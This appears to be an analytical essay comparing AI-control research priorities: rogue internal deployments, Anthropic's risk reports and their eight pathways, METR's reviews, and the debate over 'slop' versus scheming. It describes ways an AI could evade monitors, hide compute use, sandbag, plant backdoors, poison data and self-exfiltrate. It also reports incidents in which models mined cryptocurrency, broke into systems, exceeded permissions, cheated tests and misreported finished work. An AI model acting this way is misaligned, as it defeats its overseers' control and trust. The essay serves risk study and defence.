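Someone would probably notice if a company lost a quarter of its computing power. If a company had 100,000 chips, all of them busy, and an AI took 25,000, the remaining work would take a third longer on average, and researchers waiting for results would complain. A one-hour job on ten chips would be easy to miss, since it would use only about 1/240,000 of the company's computing that day. The deployment in Greenblatt's severity argument is therefore much easier to notice than the kind an AI could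 most easily start.

Shlegeris described how a small deployment might grow into a large one. He thought that an AI with even ten chips for an hour could take thousands of unrestricted actions, and could use them to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. This route is plausible, but it adds steps that can fail. The AI has to find a weakness within its hour, obtain more chips and then hide its growing use of computing power.

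Greenblatt considered this objection himself. He thought a deployment on this scale was most plausible once AIs were running most AI research with little supervision, because people would then know much less about what was happening on their machines. If agents design the experiments, estimate how many chips each needs and write the reports, a manager may have no independent idea of how much computing the work should take. He also expected the AIs to be fast and well coordinated, perhaps enough to outpace people checking whether the records agreed.

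*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* gives the same reason for concern, that developers would not know what code was running on their own computers. It cites Shlegeris on rogue deployments, so it adds little independent support. It predicts that the danger will appear once AI agents have automated most of a company's research and engineering, which it defines as the point when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the human engineers and researchers.

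A company could reach that point while people still directed most of its projects, as they did at Anthropic in 2026 even though Claude was writing most of the code. Greenblatt's condition is that AIs run the research, which had not yet happened at Anthropic, according to its figures. But the loss of human knowledge that worried him could begin earlier, because people can choose every project without knowing what much of the code does.

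Greenblatt also pointed out that an AI would need about as much independent ability to keep up such a deception as to automate large parts of AI research, so the threat is less urgent for models well below that level. He thought rogue internal deployments would more clearly be possible for AIs far beyond human ability, unless the defences had advanced equally far. But control researchers do not expect their methods to hold against such AIs, so the case for prioritising these deployments depends on their being feasible earlier. Greenblatt called their feasibility in that earlier period "quite unclear".

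*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the training of a model called ROME, provides the best evidence among published incidents that an AI can misuse a developer's chips without the developer immediately realising it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as faulty network settings or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, and when the researchers compared the firewall's records with their own logs, they found that the model was responsible. Although none of its tasks called for it, the model had diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency and, in one case, had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access.

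Nothing in the training curves had alerted the team, so an AI can take computing power without obviously affecting the measurements that researchers normally watch. The company's ordinary security equipment did raise warnings, however. Some came from traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which a copy that stayed inside the datacentre need not produce. Others came from attempts to reach the company's internal network, which a spreading deployment might well repeat. *Let It Flow* does not report what share of the chips the model diverted, so the incident is better evidence about small thefts than about losing a quarter of a datacentre.

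The incident also falls short of a planned rogue deployment. The researchers regarded the behaviour as a side effect of training the model to use tools. In July 2026, Phuong and colleagues still described the threats on their list as theoretical and knew of no AI that had coherently pursued such goals without prompting. METR has since assessed the risk of rogue deployments directly.

Phuong and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that AIs would coordinate as well as Greenblatt expected. Unlike a human spy, an AI attacker inside a company would consist of many separate copies, each running for a limited time and often losing its memory afterwards, so a long campaign would require some way of passing plans from one copy to the next. The copies would have an advantage over human spies, though, because together they might already have access to most of the systems they needed. Phuong and colleagues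 added that coordination could become trivial if companies gave their agents a shared memory.

An AI also has to do its first planning while its developer is still monitoring it. At Google DeepMind, this includes monitoring the agents' reasoning. Phuong and colleagues called this a major advantage that defenders have against AI agents but not against human insiders, and they also planned for the possibility of losing this advantage.

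AIs may not need to hide a large number of chips. Phuong and colleagues listed a separate threat in which AIs run on the company's servers with every safety measure switched on, but have made those measures partly ineffective. The company's records would then show the right number of jobs on the right machines. If the monitor missed everything important, the result could be nearly as bad as a rogue internal deployment, although on Greenblatt's definition it would probably fall under the security failures ranked third. This supports giving priority to security invariants in general, but weakens the case for treating completely unmonitored copies as a separate problem.

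### Security specialists and Redwood's later view

The seriousness of the threat depends largely on how companies arrange their agents' work. Shlegeris wrote in his original post that whether rogue internal deployments were a problem at all depended on the kind of access the AIs needed. He thought they were probably a serious problem if the AIs did a lot of research with direct access to model weights. In that case, rogue deployments would be very hard to rule out with confidence, even with a simple monitoring system.

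A company could instead keep the weights on separate machines that agents can reach only through a limited set of requests. Companies already divide responsibilities this way among human staff, so that an administrator who can change a system cannot also erase the record of the change. But AI research often involves altering models, training them and changing the software that runs them. An agent confined to a narrow set of requests would have to wait for a person whenever it needed something else, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to widen the agent's access. Shlegeris did not know how expensive it would be to require adequate monitoring of all internal AI use.

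Ordinary security work might deal with much of the threat. Shlegeris noted that people can start rogue internal deployments too. An employee might run a model unmonitored for personal gain, and hackers who could not steal the weights might run the model on the developer's own servers. He thought that defenses against both might mostly be enough against scheming AIs of roughly human ability. Greenblatt agreed that conventional security would help with many of his priorities, but expected measures designed specifically for untrusted AI to add a great deal at fairly low cost. If Shlegeris is right, an extra control researcher might achieve less here than the severity of the threat suggests, because security staff would do much of the work anyway.

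Shlegeris reaffirmed this ranking in a later note on his post, writing that the point still seemed very important and that people reducing the risk from agents inside AI companies should probably think more about rogue internal deployments than about self-exfiltration. He did not say that new evidence had made rogue deployments more feasible.

Redwood Research's later post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that some AIs might consider strategies as ambitious as a rogue internal deployment only after the company has put them to work, when they can reach more computing power and the strategy makes more sense as a way to score well on a task. Unlike a schemer, an AI that acquired such aims only in use would have had nothing to hide during training and testing, so it could be dangerous with less capability than a schemer would need. It would still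 need to be able to carry out the plan, and such a model seems more likely to make a small, clumsy attempt than to take over a datacentre.

Security specialists have not clearly endorsed putting this threat first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society through interviews and a workshop. The experts ranked further work on how an advanced AI might attack the infrastructure it runs on fifth for cost-effectiveness, but it was not among their ten most important areas. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance, and their top ten also included two kinds of hardware protection for model weights.

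This is only a partial reply to Greenblatt. The experts ranked projects across all of AI security, where theft by foreign governments is a central concern, while he ranked only dangers from misaligned AI. Their third most important area, better permission systems for AI agents, might also make rogue deployments harder. Shlegeris co-wrote the paper, as did staff of Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could gain from some of the paper's recommendations.

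The high score for cost-effectiveness is consistent with Greenblatt's own request for security experts to look into feasibility. The invented figures used earlier to illustrate the formula show how much the experts' answer could change the comparison. If every model is certain to attack, work on rogue internal deployments is worth only slightly more than work on sabotaged safety research, which is worth 1.8. The two are equal if the rogue deployment's chance of success falls from 20% to 18%. If it falls to 5%, work on rogue deployments is worth only 0.5, and the severity would have to rise from 100 to 360, twelve times that of sabotaged research, for the two to be equal again.

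## The case for assessing every pathway: Anthropic's risk reports

Greenblatt ranked threats from AIs that mostly did not exist yet, so his order depends on guesses about how companies will use them. Anthropic instead lists the main pathways by which its current models could contribute to a catastrophe, and judges each by the evidence about those models and their safeguards. A threat that Greenblatt ranked near the top can get a low rating if today's models are too unreliable to carry it out. A better model or a broken safeguard can change that rating a few months later.

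Anthropic first tried the method in 2025 on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for duties that might arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. The policy required a written case on misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

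### Eight routes to a later catastrophe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 names eight pathways, which fall into four pairs.

Two of the pathways concern AI safety research. A model might sandbag across many research tasks, or it might undermine one particular project, such as a test that would otherwise show the next model to be dangerous.

A model could also help future misaligned models. It might put a backdoor (a hidden weakness that a later model could use) in the company's code, or poison the data that will train its successor. Neither act has to do harm at the time, so the company may discover the damage only when it is already dealing with a more capable AI.

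Escape from oversight accounts for two more pathways: self-exfiltration, after which the AI operates on its own, and a rogue internal deployment that persists.

The remaining two pathways occur inside other organisations that use Claude. A model could spoil research at another well-funded AI developer, or distort decisions in a major government, for example by slanting the briefings it prepares for officials.

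Anthropic gave these acts priority because they could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 4% to 6%, not because it treats any of them as the catastrophe itself. It considered such harm very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex work and people reviewed what they did, but highly plausible if models ran large technical projects with as little supervision as senior engineers get. Claude now does most of Anthropic's coding, which has moved the company closer to the second situation.

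Most of this overlaps with Greenblatt's list. The main difference is that attacks on outside organisations, which he ranked last, count only if they serve one of the eight pathways.

### From nine pathways to six, and back to eight

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low, but not negligible |
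| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | 8 | Low |

The drop from nine pathways to eight left the rating almost unchanged. The exact number matters little because one broad heading can always cover two narrow ones, and because the pathways are meant as examples. The summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the original nine as "representative".

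Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains the cut to six pathways. Only certain customers could use Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought this reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave out the pathways through other developers and governments. It kept the other six because the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the actions involved. The reasoning is sound for use by the general public but weaker for selected customers, since a model needs access to only one important organisation to do harm there.

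By August the restriction no longer applied. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use, and both outside pathways were back on the list. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the threat. In February it included inadvertent harm by a model, even through innocent mistakes in high-stakes work, but from April it excluded "honest mistakes". An agent that carelessly ruined a safety experiment would therefore have counted in February but not in August. The rating rose despite the narrower definition.

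### How the August report breaks down the risk

In April, Anthropic asked how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt was to succeed, much like p and q in the earlier formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is more detailed and concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses internally and does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

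The August report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, so the same model can be misaligned in one situation and not in another. Under this definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect what the model does and a reasonable person who understood it completely would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. A computation can meet this definition even if nobody is able to observe it.

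Anthropic then divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that people already have reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of the model's work, so Anthropic would expect signs of it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For the two unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways. It breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

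risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The total for the eight pathways is the sum of the three results. Anthropic judges the factors in words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
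| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, judged together with harm | Low, judged together with chance | Low |

Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it does little damage. For example, Claude sometimes oversteps its permissions to finish a difficult task, but Anthropic sees no sign that it has a larger aim in doing so.

The assessment of pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on how likely it is to exist. Anthropic argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no sign of it, that models deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to recognise, that its training process was somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and that its tests found none. In April, Anthropic gave the comparison with earlier models less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than previous models had been of theirs.

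The safeguards matter most for the other two kinds. For reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to make several attempts, many of them where the company was monitoring. It expects the monitors to flag at least one attempt and staff to then fix the problem. Like the random checks in the earlier example, these safeguards protect much better against a long campaign than against a single harmful action. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic likewise found strong reassurance about plans that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less about one-off harmful actions.

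### Whether hidden misconduct would come to light

The first claim in Anthropic's August risk report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat Anthropic's methods for examining and restraining them. Most of the other claims depend on this one, because finding no evidence of misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have left some.

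Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic initially sees a 5% chance that a new model has severe pervasive misalignment, then looks for signs of it and finds none. If the search would detect such a model 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it would detect one only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 4%.

A model that can hide from its examiners can probably hide from monitors as well. Suppose 30% of the harm would get past the safeguards if the model were bad at hiding, and 90% if it were good at it. Multiplying these shares by the chance of misalignment, 0.5% in the first case and 4% in the second, gives 0.15% and 3.6%, so the risk is 24 times as high if the model hides well. Even if Anthropic were 90% sure that its models hid badly, nearly three quarters of the total risk would come from the other 10%. A better test of models' ability to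 hide might therefore do more to settle the overall rating than studying any one pathway more closely.

Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's view that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so there is less reason to expect the remaining safeguards to catch it. As with Gomez's scenarios, multiplying the factors as if they were independent will make the risk look too small.

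The evidence that models lack covert abilities comes largely from tests, in which Claude does badly at complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of the reasoning it does write, disguising its actions and choosing the right moment to act. Mowshowitz thought the claim that models lack these abilities was probably true for now, but noted that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise the tests. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these abilities. According to Mowshowitz, it also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

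Misconduct can also go unnoticed when a model is not hiding it. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not know this in February, when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. It found the incident only in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but had not covered this one. Mowshowitz took the late discovery of those three as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice something worse.

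Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that it has not missed another break-in of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about sabotaged research, because the search began by looking for signs of internet access, and an agent can hold back a good idea without leaving such signs.

An accident inside Anthropic exposed another gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes an employee whose AI use the company was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that also ran outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs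 and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to check.

Nothing in this account suggests that the agents planned to escape oversight. Still, they were unmonitored and close to sensitive resources, which is much of what Greenblatt wanted companies to prevent. A model's inability to hide what it does offers little protection when nobody is checking. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the accident, although its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee.

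### Which pathways have the weakest cover

Anthropic makes a separate argument about sandbagging on safety research, because sandbagging may not involve a distinct forbidden act that a monitor could catch. The company acknowledges that such sandbagging is hard to detect, but thinks that people would probably notice it and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic would probably catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but he was less confident about work that suffers because the model lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent.

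The case on code backdoors relies partly on work that Anthropic has not yet done. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that mitigation "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. He wanted it to specify what would trigger that investment and what the work would involve. A backdoor may also need only one successful action, so the argument that monitors would catch at least one of many attempts is weaker here.

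Anthropic also has less control over what happens inside other companies and governments, and in February it acknowledged that it knew less about how they used its models. In August it judged catastrophic harm from outside use to be unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic. But it called prevention of outside harm only "somewhat likely", while it called prevention of most internal harms "likely". The outside pathways rank low because Anthropic expects fewer attempts there, even though it has less confidence in the safeguards.

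Anthropic is less concerned about rogue internal deployment than its place at the top of Greenblatt's list would suggest. It treats rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration as the main routes to irreversible harm from internal use, but expects to detect and stop both. This does not directly contradict Greenblatt, who was most worried about a later period when AIs would run most research with little supervision. But Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic could reliably stop future attempts at self-exfiltration, and saw no reason to assume the consequences would be mild if Model 2 escaped.

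A research team could use the reports to choose its next project by looking for pathways where Anthropic has the least evidence or relies on safeguards it has not built. But the reports do not include estimates of how much a year's work would reduce each risk, so the pathway with the weakest defences is not necessarily the best one to work on.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

The rating had nearly changed before. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk given in the summary of Mythos 5's system card, the technical document published with a new model, from "low" to "very low". In April, it had rated Mythos Preview as riskier than earlier models because the model was more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that this standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

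In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". The *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from one set of tests, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It examined them in October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

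Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz disagreed, partly because the report's total also includes misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers, for example by tampering with a model's training. Anthropic rated that risk alone as "low", so the total must be at least "low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although he did not think the labels had strict definitions.

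Raising the rating was still reasonable. The incidents did not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways, but they gave Anthropic reason to trust its evidence less, and that evidence supports its conclusions about every pathway.

### Whether the list is complete

Anthropic claims that its eight pathways cover the threat well enough to base its overall rating on them. Its main argument is that it looked hard for plausible routes and found these eight. This gives little protection against a route nobody at the company has imagined.

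Mowshowitz compared the problem to testing a model on questions it has already studied. Anthropic built its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against them does not show how it would handle a threat it had not anticipated. A fairer test would use threats that the safeguards' designers had not considered. An outside team could construct such threats and see whether the existing safeguards stopped them, though it might overlook many of the same threats that Anthropic did.

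He also thought the list focuses too much on AIs that intend harm, and pointed to OpenAI, where agents pursuing other goals had disrupted part of the training process. Anthropic's definitions partly answer this objection. In April it explicitly included unintended harm caused by a misaligned action. An agent that ruined a safety experiment by breaking the rules to finish a task would therefore count, but one that ruined it through an honest mistake would not. The AI control researcher Alex Mallen has made a related criticism, that such reports should focus on fitness-seeking models.

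The rating for deliberately engineered misalignment relies partly on people's motives. Anthropic argues that secretly planting a capable backdoor in a model would be difficult and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might corrupt a model for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to favour one faction in the company without wishing to harm anyone else.

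### METR's reviews

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR has provided much of the outside scrutiny, with varying access to Anthropic's evidence.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. For a review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, METR again received an unredacted version, along with other private evidence, and used its own measurements of how long a software task Claude models could complete. It reviewed two versions of the report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the later one. In February and March, a METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe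 as those the company already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

METR's review of the misalignment section of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning but have to take the company's account of its tests and monitoring largely on trust.

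Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the reports since April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report.

METR had much fuller access when it examined the report's separate section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But Anthropic had concluded that those models had not passed its early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research, and METR thought they might plausibly have done so. Jurkovic and colleagues had no comparable data to check whether the models could hide misconduct.

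## The case that poor safety research matters more than scheming

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) predicted that the most likely cause of human extinction is safety research that looks right but is wrong, though no one meant to deceive. If he is right, most of the danger falls outside both Greenblatt's ranking, which concerns AIs that work against their developers, and Anthropic's recent risk reports, which leave out honest mistakes.

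Wentworth simplifies the future of AI into two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves hard technical problems that nobody now knows how to solve. Control researchers hope to use the early systems to help solve them, so the most important thing about those systems is the quality of their research.

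He expects much of it to be "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. Slop is especially dangerous here because researchers can't safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence by building one. A company could therefore mistake a plan that doesn't work for a solution and go ahead.

The early AI in this scenario has no hostile aim. Wentworth describes control research as dealing only with deliberate subversion by early transformative AI, so he concludes that it addresses a small part of the total risk. He accepts that early AI might have a 2% to 20% chance of scheming successfully, but thinks that most of the danger lies elsewhere. At the upper end of that range, though, scheming is not a very small part of the risk.

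He thought adding more stages would not save the case for control, because each generation of AI would have to do sound research on the next, all the way up to superintelligence. If, for illustration, each handover had a 90% chance of resting on sound research, five in a row would succeed only 59% of the time. He also doubted that methods for restraining early AI would work on superintelligence, and control researchers mostly agree. Shlegeris thought the methods would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models.

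### Failures that need no hostile AI

Wentworth listed several variants of his story. In one, the AI is sycophantic and supplies clever arguments that the safety team's favourite ideas will work. In others, the company is at fault. Its leaders never ask the safety team to work on superintelligence, or they ask only to make the project look responsible. A team might also find a sound solution, but a large and unwieldy organisation then implements a simplified version that fails.

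Checks can go wrong as well. Researchers might ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get back reassuring arguments with fatal gaps, because persuading them is easier than solving the problem. They might correctly establish that the AI is not scheming and take this as a sign that its research is correct. A test designed to distinguish real solutions from slop might measure something else.

One commenter objected that no technical research can fix negligent leadership, and that researchers who fool themselves would ruin every kind of safety work, so singling out control made little sense. Wentworth replied that technical understanding does help with these problems, because once people understand a field as well as they understand electrical engineering, managers can apply it, regulators can base rules on it, and ordinary researchers can work in it without misleading themselves. He conceded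 that several other kinds of safety research have the same weakness as control. His argument therefore favours work that produces deep understanding, and would exclude much of what companies now call alignment research.

### Why safety research is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) developed the same worry in more detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They considered a company that uses each generation of agents to study the next one and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. Even if the agents doing this research are not scheming, the company could end up with a convincing estimate that is badly wrong.

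The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a far more capable one. Checking that an experiment's code runs, by contrast, has a clear standard of success. Other sciences have made similar errors of judgement and recovered. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A company that is wrong about superintelligence may not be able to correct itself, because it could deploy the system before it finds the error.

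Combining evidence is another of these tasks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Suppose also that each study would miss a scheming model half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that every study would miss a scheming model if it were. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40. Each study could report its own result accurately, and the company would still underestimate the risk a hundredfold by treating them as independent. (The figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar case of ten papers that share an assumption.)

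Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI, partly because training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a scheming test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. If agents later design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure could affect all the research that relies on it.

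Some current models already oversell their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues noted that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often subtly wrong research survives a careful review. Wentworth's argument depends on that rate, which is also the hardest to measure.

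Bowkis and colleagues also did not compare poor research with sabotage. The plan they examined only works if the first generation of agents is not scheming, and they set sabotage aside as a separate way for it to fail. They make a strong case that ruling out scheming is not enough, but scheming could still be the larger risk.

AI does much better when researchers can measure success. In a study of ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, Anthropic found that automated researchers could improve a model's safety scores without reducing its other abilities. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The treated model also behaved more safely in a separate audit that used longer conversations. This is good evidence that agents can repair faults that people know how to measure, but it doesn't show whether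 people are measuring the right faults.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that choosing what to measure is harder to automate than running experiments, which agents will soon do in large numbers. He groups choosing measures with conceptual research, where there is no reliable signal of progress, and thinks the prospect of so many experiments makes good measures more urgent. A company could even be better at building aligned systems than at measuring whether they are aligned, in which case training a model to improve its score might make it less safe.

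Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He agreed that conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because having people think about it is a weak test. But he thought automated experiments could greatly improve the methods people use to judge it. This would answer much of Wentworth's argument if methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions whose answers are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues regard that as an open problem.

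A commenter had asked Wentworth whether elegant solutions to old puzzles in physics or biology would show that AI could produce more than slop. Wentworth expected the same AI to make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the answers but produce slop in alignment, because training rewards correct answers in those fields and persuasive ones in alignment. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Yair Halberstadt (2026) drew a more optimistic lesson in *Why I support prosaic alignment*. He wants researchers to break alignment into concrete mathematical problems that later models could solve. That would make much of the work easier to check, although someone would still have to judge whether a theorem captured what people mean by a safe AI.

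### Shlegeris's replies

Shlegeris answered Wentworth in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it did not convince him that control should get less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it seemed "quite robustly good" to prevent early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale, and that sceptics had to explain why the world could ignore that danger. He had not published a detailed estimate of the danger's importance. Such an estimate is difficult partly because it depends on forecasts such as whether escaped AIs would push companies into building superintelligences they could not control.

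Shlegeris also thought Wentworth had defined the field too narrowly, since control includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs. His team had mostly studied concentrated catastrophes because they were technically simpler, but it planned to do more work on getting such research. On this view, as in Greenblatt's ranking, control covers deliberately bad safety research. But Shlegeris said that getting good research from AIs that are not scheming was a separate problem, though he was glad to see people work on it. Wentworth's main story therefore falls outside control as Shlegeris defined it. The field has since moved closer to that story. *ControlConf 2026* lists poor work on hard-to-check tasks among the dangers from fitness-seeking models.

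They also disagreed about how easily people could catch an AI giving false answers. Shlegeris considered an AI that occasionally lies when asked a question that would take a person eight hours to answer. He suggested that a company could ask the question twice in different forms and demand an explanation each time. He thought even a brilliant liar would struggle to produce two consistent explanations for the same wrong answer. Wentworth replied that a capable AI would choose its wrong answer deliberately. It could knowingly make a natural mistake, or repeat what most experts wrongly believe, and then the two answers would agree. He thought solving this problem would take more than asking twice, but he did not claim it was very hard.

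Shlegeris thought that slop would probably be much harder to deal with if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth replied that they probably would not be scheming, or at least not competently enough for it to be the main obstacle. He argued that if today's levels of slop and scheming both continued, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to aligning superintelligence.

That fits what companies have seen so far. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents and, according to *ControlConf 2026*, has found other misbehaviour but no scheming. However, most of the conference's keynote speakers thought that most of the risk still lies ahead, so the kinds of misbehaviour seen today may be a poor guide to future threats. Wentworth expected scheming to be manageable partly because people might still be able to catch it by reading an AI's reasoning, but Bowen Baker of OpenAI warned the conference that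 this ability is fragile.

About eight months after his post, Wentworth noted that he and Shlegeris had identified a crux, but that neither had made a full case for his side. Wentworth expected scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

### A two-stage model

Another commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages. In this model, humanity survives only if it gets through both:

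chance of survival = (1 − risk from early AI) × (1 − risk from superintelligence)

The commenter assumed a 10% risk from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. A billion dollars spent on control would cut the risk from early AI to 5%, and the same amount spent on alignment would cut the risk from superintelligence to 98%, in each case roughly doubling the odds of surviving that stage. The last row of the table drops the assumption that control has no effect on the risk from superintelligence.

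| Spending | Risk from early AI | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| Control that also protects alignment research | 5% | 98.5% | 1.425% |

In this model, spending on alignment raises the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points and spending on control raises it by 0.05, so alignment does 18 times as much good. The commenter concluded that both were worth billions of dollars and that the model was not really a case against control. That is true for a donor who can afford both, but a donor with only one billion should spend it on alignment, even if the money reduced the risk from superintelligence by only a tenth as much as the commenter supposed.

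But the two stages are unlikely to be independent. Early AIs would do much of the research on superintelligence, so preventing them from sabotaging it should make the later stage safer too. If control also cut the risk from superintelligence to 98.5%, survival would rise to 1.425%, and control would achieve more than half as much as alignment. If control cut that risk to 98.1%, it would achieve about as much as alignment. The actual reduction depends on how much research scheming AIs would otherwise spoil, and whether that research would have been any good without sabotage. If Wentworth is right about slop, protecting the research from sabotage achieves little.

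The result also depends heavily on the assumed 99% risk from superintelligence. If that risk were only 10%, the same as the risk from early AI, and alignment spending could halve it, control and alignment would each raise the chance of survival from 81% to 85.5%. If the risk were 50% and alignment spending could cut it to about 33%, alignment would raise the chance of survival by six times as much as control would.

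Estimates of the danger differ widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models well aligned but remained very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

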